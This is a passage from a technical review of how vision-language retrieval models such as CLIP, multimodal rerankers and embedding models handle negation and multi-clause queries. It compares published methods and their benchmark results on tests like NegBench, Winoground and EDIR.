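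These figures use parses supplied with the benchmark. With parses from GPT-4.1-mini instead, the corrected CLIP still scored 85.2%, but the captions are short templates. The method scored 90.4% when CLIP could reliably detect every object in an example and 76.0% when it detected at least one poorly.

Choosing between two captions doesn't test how well the method retrieves images. On queries of the form "no X", inverting the presence score ranked an image without X above one with X 88.7% of the time, up from 11.2% for plain CLIP. This result reflects CLIP's ordinary ability to detect X, since inverting the score reverses the ranking. The researchers also compared several combining rules with CLIP on longer captions from NegBench, with all figures given as percentages.

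| Method | FACTOR-Bench | COCO multiple choice | Recall@5, negated COCO queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 58.3 | 39.3 | 48.0 |
| Minimum | 87.5 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| Product | 86.8 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Power mean, *γ* = −1 | 85.5 | 60.3 | 50.8 |
| Power mean, *γ* = 0.5 | 83.4 | 61.7 | 51.6 |
| Power mean, without the whole-query score | 89.4 | 56.4 | 34.5 |

Among the rules that keep CLIP's score for the whole query, the minimum did best on FACTOR-Bench's short captions, but it barely improved retrieval. Softer rules did better on the longer captions, probably because under a strict rule one unreliable concept score can push the right image below a wrong one, as it does in case C.

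Dropping CLIP's score for the whole query lowered Recall@5 from 50.8% to 34.5%. A list of objects omits the setting, the style and how the objects relate. NDCR's collapse without its modifier suggests the same problem. A mismatch between BART and CLIP can't explain the drop in Recall@5, because CLIP encodes both the concepts and the full text.

None of these rules matched the 53.6% that Pokhrel and colleagues got by deleting the negated phrase, so the retrieval gain is not evidence that exclusion worked.

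With stored concept vectors, scoring 500,000 images took 3.18 milliseconds instead of 3.05. These times exclude the call to GPT-4.1-mini, which would almost certainly take far longer than the search. The method also changes nothing when a query has no explicit "and", "or" or negation, as in "a dog chasing a cat". About 97.5% of COCO captions fall into this group. Factored inference therefore addresses errors with logical words, and usually wouldn't help when the model misses a detail such as "half-erased" or "left hand".

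### Matching each clause to part of the image

A clause often describes a small part of a picture. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, split the image as well as the text. A language model extracts segments such as "black cat" and "white dog", along with the full statement that relates them. The system cuts the image into overlapping rectangles of several sizes, finds the crop that best matches each segment and averages the results:

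$$s(I,T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{i}\,v_i^{\top}t_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of crop *i* and $t_j$ is the vector of segment *j*. Because each segment can match a different crop, the search no longer relies on a single text vector. If the picture shows a white cat and a black dog, no crop of a single animal fits "black cat" well, whereas the vector of the whole picture combines "black", "white", "cat" and "dog".

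The researchers tested sets of two images and two captions, with words swapped between the captions. The table gives the percentage of sets for which the model retrieved the right image for both captions, where chance is 25%. BiVLC and Winoground show everyday scenes, and BiSCoR-Ctrl shows computer-generated shapes.

| Model | BiVLC | Winoground | BiSCoR-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.2 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
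| CLIP with crops and segments | 22.6 | 15.8 | 33.2 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 9.2 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| The same, with crops and segments | 36.5 | 24.0 | 62.5 |

The gains are large on generated shapes and smaller on everyday scenes, where only the SigLIP 2 models on BiVLC rose above chance. Each BiVLC set pairs a photograph with a synthetic image, and the original models tend to score the synthetic one higher for either caption. Crops reduce this preference, so part of the BiVLC gain may have little to do with clauses. Many Winoground captions are as short as "a snake eats a bird", which leaves almost nothing to split.

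Miranda and colleagues report that splitting only the text barely helps and sometimes hurts. This is true of the generated shapes, where segments without crops moved CLIP from 4.8% to 5.1% at telling colours apart, and adding crops raised it to 80.3%. On the everyday scenes used for development, however, segments alone raised the largest SigLIP 2 model from 9.1% to 34.4%, and adding crops raised it to 54.3%. The average of the clause vectors can evidently be a better text vector than the vector for the whole description, even though it is still a single vector.

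Cropping also loses information about size, because enlarging a crop to the model's input size makes a small object look large. The largest model got only 30.5% on exchanged sizes, compared with 96.4% on exchanged colours. Negation would be another problem, although the researchers didn't test it. An absence has to hold in every crop, but almost any photograph of a written-on board has a corner without writing, and "no text" could match that corner perfectly. NAES avoids this problem for queries that contain only denials, because it relies on the crop with the strongest evidence of the object.

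The best version uses 270 crops per image, and a version that takes less computation uses 86. A photo archive can compute the crops' vectors in advance because they don't depend on the query. With 512 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, storing 270 vectors for each of a million images would take about 276 gigabytes, compared with about one gigabyte for a single vector per image.

Vongala, Srivastava and Košecká (2025), in *Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities*, choose the regions to fit the query. GPT-3.5 extracts the objects and relations from the caption, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written phrase, locates each one. The system blacks out everything else, encodes what remains with CLIP and adds the result to the vector of the whole image:

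$$v'=v+\sum_{k}s_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the vector of region *k* and $s_k$ is the region's similarity to its phrase. The final score compares $v'$ with the vector of the full caption.

On ComVG, where a model has to match a caption to one of two images that differ in a subject, relation or object, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.9%. It rose by 3.8 points when the subject differed but by only 0.9 when the relation did. For ordinary searches, Vongala and colleagues report that re-ranking CLIP's top ten images improved Recall@1 by 12% on Flickr30k but by just 0.4% on COCO.

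This design changes the image vector but still relies on one vector for the text. If that vector barely encodes a clause, better regions can't restore it. The method could even make matching worse for "there is no text". If GPT-3.5 listed "text" as an object, the detector would find the handwriting, and adding that region would move the image vector closer to a caption that mentions text. The regions also depend on the query, so the system has to run the detector and the image encoder again for every candidate. The researchers acknowledge the delay but give no timings.

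### Bad splits and lost cross-references

Mistakes in splitting a description carry over into its scores. Miranda and colleagues checked the cases in which their largest model failed and found that 59% of the text segments were wrong, with missing objects, invented details or different numbers of segments for the two captions. They don't report the error rate for successful cases, so this doesn't show that the bad segments caused the failures. When the language model was given both captions at once, it produced better segments, but the share of sets in which every choice was correct rose by only 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

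Negations are especially easy to lose. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied methods that turn a caption into yes/no questions for a multimodal language model to answer, usually to check generated images. One established method first reduces the caption to a list of objects, attributes and relations. Because this list cannot record an absence, it came out empty for 47% of the negated captions in NegBench.

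Even a correct question can lead to a wrong score. Many such methods treat "yes" as the right answer to every question, so an image that matches "a kitchen without a toaster" loses points when the model correctly answers "no" to "Is there a toaster?" Accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions was 19.1% under this rule. Ramos and colleagues instead have the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone, and reward agreement. This raised accuracy to 88.3% with the same questions. Asking a single question about the whole caption already gave 84.7%, so splitting added little for this model once the scoring was right.

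Inverting an object's score isn't enough for clauses about attributes or actions. Pokhrel and colleagues rewrote the negated clause as its opposite, so that "silver refrigerator is not open" became "silver refrigerator that is open", and subtracted the rewritten text's score. This raised CLIP's accuracy on NegRefCOCOg from 58.0% to 60.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 58 phrases about attributes or states, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 44.8%.

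Splitting can also cut the links between clauses. Suppose the description is "a man stands at a whiteboard, holding a marker", but the photograph shows one man at a whiteboard and another holding a marker. Each clause is true of the photograph on its own, so the image scores well whether the clause scores are combined by mean, product or minimum. This is a common risk in ImageCoDe, where 41.5% of the labelled descriptions use words like "he" or "it" to refer back to something.

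The same loss can cause two different captions to produce identical questions. When Ramos and colleagues tested the list-based method on Winoground, this happened in 13% of the pairs. Generating questions directly from the full caption raised the share of sets in which every choice was correct from 44.8% to 65.8%.

Adding back a score for the whole caption can restore some of the lost context. On GenAI-Bench, a set of generated images that people rated for how well they fit their prompts, the separate questions correlated with the human ratings at 0.67, the whole-caption question at 0.70, and their average at 0.72. But averaging can't recover every connection between details that the split removes. In the photograph with two men, the whole-caption score has to detect that the wrong man holds the marker, the kind of detail the split was supposed to make easier to check.

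## Models that read the text and the image together

A model that processes the text and the image together can check each clause against the picture without reducing the description to a single vector. This removes most of the failures with negation when the model processes one image at a time. Ramos and colleagues asked a multimodal language model a single question about each whole caption in NegBench's COCO test, and its accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 39.2% for CLIP.

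A large collection contains too many images for a joint model to check each one, so a dual encoder still has to pick the candidates, and it may leave out the right image.

### Questions about one image

Processing text and image together isn't enough, since the early cross-encoders UNITER and ViLBERT did no better than CLIP on ImageCoDe. A language model trained on large amounts of text seems to matter too. LLaVA, an early open multimodal language model, clearly beat the CLIP models on NegBench's multiple-choice questions about photographs and generated images. LLaVA gets its visual input from a CLIP image encoder, so that encoder must supply enough information to answer many of the questions that CLIP gets wrong.

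The researchers suggest that the improvement comes from LLaVA's language model, which learned from ordinary text containing many negations. The comparison doesn't isolate the language model's effect, because LLaVA also received all four captions in one prompt, while CLIP scored each caption separately.

Smaller multimodal language models still make many mistakes when a question contains a negation. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, tried to reduce these mistakes without any training. Their method has four steps:

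1. Replace the specific words in the question with placeholders, so that "Which animal is not standing?" becomes "Which X is not Y?"
2. Find three example questions of the same form, with answers.
3. Have the model write a one-sentence strategy for questions of this form, and store it for reuse.
4. Put the form and the strategy in front of the original question.

They tested it on NegVQA, a set of negated questions with two answer options each, so guessing is right half the time. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the mismatched version, the model got the form and strategy for a randomly chosen question type.

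| Model | Question alone | Mismatched strategy | Matched strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6 | 71.0 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2 | 75.4 | 76.3 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the strategy has to match the question. That holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, but InternVL3-8B gained 11 of its 14 points from a mismatched strategy, and LLaVA-OneVision2-8B got most of its gain that way too. The strategies may also work partly because they suit the format of the test. In one of them, the model is told to choose "the option that specifies the incorrect attribute or action". With two options, that means choosing the other answer, but a search doesn't offer such a pair.

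A fixed rule to drop the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option was less reliable. It helped both InternVL3 models but lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score from 51.0% to 29.8%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often answered the positive question without then switching to the other option.

The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions that express a negation without using "not", "no" or "without". On these, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 50.5% to 67.6% and GPT-4o's from 56.6% to 64.2%. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may score higher.

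A search system can avoid most of this difficulty by asking the model only positive questions, as Sammani and colleagues do when they use Qwen3-VL to judge their search results.

### What a second stage can and cannot recover

The Qwen3-VL reranker by Li and colleagues can serve as the second stage of a search. It gives one score for the whole query, so checking the whiteboard query clause by clause would take three runs per image, one each for the man, the marker and the text. The reranker also takes an instruction that defines what counts as a match, which an operator could use to tell it to reject any image that violates a clause.

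In a two-stage search, the share of queries for which the right image ends up first is

$$P=R_k\,a$$

where $R_k$ is the share of queries for which the dual encoder puts the right image among its top *k*, and *a* is how often the joint model then ranks that image first.

Suppose an archive has 200 photographs of the man at the whiteboard with the marker, and only one shows a blank board. If the dual encoder ignores "there is no text" and ranks these 200 above everything else, the blank board is equally likely to be in any of the 200 positions. A joint model that reranks only the first ten results would therefore find it for 5% of such queries, even if the model never made a mistake. Reranking 100 candidates would raise the figure to 50%, and reranking all 200 would raise it to 100%. Affirmation bias would lower the chances for the shorter lists by moving boards with handwriting above the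 blank one.

CLIP ranks the labelled image in its top five for 47.9% of NegBench's negated COCO queries (its Recall@5). A second stage that reranks only those five candidates can't rank the labelled image first for a larger share of queries.

Longer candidate lists raise the limit but require more computation. At the speed that Dutta and Kanungo measured for GPT-4.1, about a quarter of a second per image, checking 200 candidates for one query would take 49 seconds, and checking a million would take about 68 hours. Running requests in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. NegBench's researchers similarly note that LLaVA can compare one image with a few captions in a prompt but can't process a whole collection of images.

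### Frontier language models against embeddings

Dutta and Kanungo's August 2026 study, which also provided the timings, compared how well four systems ranked candidate images when the right one was always included. The queries were 1,000 captions from Flickr30k. For each one, a separate text-only model picked the 24 wrong images with the most similar captions from a pool of 5,000, so none of the four systems influenced which images it was tested on. The language models received all 25 images in one prompt, in random order, while the embedding models scored each image separately.

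| Model | Type | Recall@1 | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 (Google) | Embedding | 80.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Language model | 79.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Language model | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| Nova 2 (Amazon) | Embedding | 67.3 | 84.4 |

The differences among the top three are small enough to be due to chance. Nova 2 is clearly behind, but the test may understate its ability because the researchers ran it in a general-purpose mode instead of the one Amazon offers for image retrieval.

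Gemini Embedding 2 and GPT-4.1 had similar totals but made some different mistakes. Both were right on 716 queries and both were wrong on 123. Only the embedding model was right on 88, and only GPT-4.1 was right on 73. A system that picked the right answer whenever either model had it would reach 87.7%, about seven points above the better model. No such system exists, but the figure suggests that combining the two models' scores might help more than replacing one model with the other.

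Dutta and Kanungo think that the embedding model tends to win when the candidates differ in fine visual details, and that the language models tend to win when comparing the candidates helps. They base this on selected examples, including one that the embedding model won by finding the right photograph even though it was dark. In some of the other examples, the supposedly wrong image fits the caption about as well as the labelled one, so some of the errors the test counts come from ambiguous captions.

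This result is weak evidence of how well models handle decisive clauses. The queries are ordinary captions, which rarely contain negation, and the wrong images have similar captions but may differ from the query in more than one clause. Gemini Embedding 2 could score 80.4% here even if it treated "there is no text" like "there is text".

Which model takes less time also depends on how people use the collection. Gemini Embedding 2 took about 12,500 seconds to encode the 5,000 images once, but then saved about 4 seconds per query compared with GPT-4.1, so it takes less total time only after about 3,000 queries. For a small collection that changes often, a language model may take less time overall.

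### Searching again when no candidate fits

A joint model can rank only the images it is given, but it can detect when none of them fits and trigger a new search. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built UniME-R1 on this idea in *Learning from Failures*. An embedding model searches the collection, and an *adviser*, a multimodal language model with 4 billion parameters, examines the top results.

For the whiteboard query, suppose the first five results all show handwriting. The adviser compares each with the query and notes which detail the search seems to have missed. It also predicts whether any of the five is a match. If it predicts a match, the system returns the five in the adviser's order. If not, the system adds these notes to the query, encodes the longer text and searches the whole collection again. The image vectors stay the same, so the operator doesn't have to rebuild the index.

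The researchers trained the adviser on 643,000 examples, some with the right answer among the candidates and some without. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly judging whether a match was present, ordering the candidates well and writing notes that improved the second search.

They tested the system on MMEB-V2, a large set of tasks with images, videos and documents. The table gives average scores for the version with the smaller embedding model.

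| Method | Image tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First search only | 69.6 | 63.5 |
| Always re-rank the candidates | 72.6 | 69.1 |
| Always search again | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| The adviser chooses | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| The better result, chosen with the answers known | 75.8 | 72.2 |

Re-ranking alone provides 5.6 of the 6.4 points the full system adds. Letting the adviser choose between re-ranking and a new search adds the other 0.8, and perfect choices would add another 2.3. A second round of the whole procedure raised the overall score to 70.5.

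The notes helped more when the adviser could see the actual retrieval results. In a separate test with a much larger adviser, the score was 65.6 with notes written from the query alone, 66.5 with notes based on random candidates, and 68.5 with notes based on the actual results. This supports the idea that a model's wrong results carry information about the clause it missed.

MMEB-V2 also includes classification and question answering, so these averages don't show how often the method recovers a missed clause. The second search has the same weakness as the first, because the notes affect it only through a text vector. If the adviser writes "the board must have no text" instead of "a blank whiteboard", affirmation bias could make the results worse. Sun and colleagues reward notes that move the query towards the right image, which should favour helpful wording, but they don't report separate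 results for negated queries.

The extra processing time is modest for a system of this kind. A query took 0.34 seconds on average, and encoding each image took 0.01 seconds. A competing system that generates reasoning for images as well as queries took 0.28 seconds per query but 0.27 seconds per image, so it would take much longer to process a large archive.

### Embeddings from multimodal language models

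A better first stage would leave fewer errors for the second to correct. Many recent embedding models start from a multimodal language model, which has already learned from large amounts of text how "no" and "except" work. The Qwen3-VL embedding model reads an instruction, then a text or an image, and then a final special token. As in CLIP, the embedding comes from that token's hidden state. In the larger version, the embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers, which still has to represent the whole description.

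Length is much less of a problem for these models. Qwen3-VL-Embedding accepts up to 32,768 tokens, so it won't cut off a paragraph. On Urban1k's long captions, UniME-V2, an earlier embedding model built on Qwen2-VL, reached a Recall@1 of 97.2% for text queries, and the larger UniME-R1 reached 99.3%, compared with 95.2% for DeBias-CLIP. As with the earlier models, these scores don't show whether one late clause can decide the result.

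The evidence on negation is weaker than it first appears. *MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval models on 200 COCO photographs, each paired with four texts of the form "The image includes a, b, c, but no d." Three of the texts were true, and the fourth either named something absent from the photograph or denied something visible. The model had to rank this false text first, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

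Only ColPali, a document retrieval model, beat chance, scoring 28.5%. Among the embedding models built on multimodal language models, GME-Qwen2-VL scored 15.0%, Ops-MM-Embedding 8.0% and MM-Embed 7.0%. OpenCLIP scored 13.0%. Even strong text-only embedding models scored only 12.0% to 16.0% when they worked from a written caption of the photograph.

Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure to reason about conflicting concepts. But retrieval models learn to give matching texts high scores, and this task requires the reverse. A model that correctly scored all four texts as matches or mismatches, but did not apply the instruction to find a contradiction, would score 0%. A score of 7% may therefore mean that the model often identified the false text and ranked it low.

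Affirmation bias could even raise a model's score on this test. When a false text denies something visible, all four things it names are in the picture, so a model that ignored "no" would tend to rank that text first and get credit. The low scores show that these models can't search for a contradiction on request, but not that they would retrieve the wrong photograph for a negated description.

### Searching with an image and an edit

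Stronger evidence comes from *composed image retrieval*, where the query combines an image with a text describing a change, such as a photograph of a desk with the instruction "remove the lamp". In *Rethinking Composed Image Retrieval Evaluation*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the EDIR test, which has 5,000 such queries and 178,645 images. They used an image editor to make several altered versions of each starting photograph. One version is the target and three others are hard negatives, so the model has to use the text to choose among similar pictures.

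The table gives Recall@1 in percent for four kinds of edit. The average covers ten embedding models built on multimodal language models. The researchers trained the last model on edited images made the same way as the test images.

| Model | Add an object | Replace an object | Remove an object | Change the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RzenEmbed-7B | 74.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| Ops-MM-Embedding | 75.0 | 66.3 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
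| Average of ten models | 58.0 | 53.8 | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| Trained on similar edits | 86.0 | 74.3 | 37.7 | 33.0 |

Models did almost three times as well on edits that add an object as on edits that remove one. The word "lamp" helps to find the target when the edit adds a lamp, but when the edit removes one, the same word describes something that should not be in the picture. If the model treats "remove the lamp" much like "lamp", it will favour images that still have one.

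Affirmation bias is probably not the whole explanation, because viewpoint changes were just as hard and don't involve removing anything. The targets also contain other edits that the query doesn't mention, and a removal, unlike an addition, gives the model no visible object to match despite those edits. Counting how many of the wrong top results still contain the removed object would help separate the two causes.

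Training on similar edits raised the score for removals to 37.7%, almost ten points above RzenEmbed's. It raised the score for additions by 12 points, so the gap between removals and additions didn't shrink. Neither EDIR nor MRMR includes Gemini Embedding 2 or Qwen3-VL-Embedding, so the newest embedding models may do better.

Another approach is to have a language model describe what the target image should look like, then search with that description. In *DCR-TSF* (October 2026), Na, Kim and Lee used Qwen2.5-VL to write two descriptions from the starting image and the edit, one detailed and one brief. For the brief one, they instructed the model to leave out anything the edit removes and not to use "no", "without" or "instead of". If an edit asks for no books, the brief description should therefore not mention books, so matching images against it won't favour or penalise those with books.

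The system then undoes some of this care by also encoding the raw edit text with CLIP and blending it with the vector of the starting image, to keep the user's original request in the search. The final query vector is a weighted average, taken along the surface of the sphere, of the two descriptions and this blend. On CIRR, a standard set of natural photographs, the blend gets half the weight and lies nine-tenths of the way from the image vector to the text vector, so the words "no books" strongly influence the search.

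Na and colleagues give examples in which the edit contained "no books" or "no human interacting" and images that violated the request ranked above the right one. They trace these errors to CLIP's handling of the raw text. The examples don't show how often this happens. Qwen2.5-VL causes other errors by describing things that aren't there, and correcting its descriptions by hand moved the right images up in the ranking.

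Dropping the raw edit entirely would hurt other searches. With the largest CLIP model, Recall@5 on CIRR was 67.0% using the two descriptions alone and 71.4% when the blend was included. A system could instead drop the raw edit only when it contains a negation. Checking for negation would take little time compared with writing the descriptions, which accounts for nearly all of each query's 3.5 seconds.
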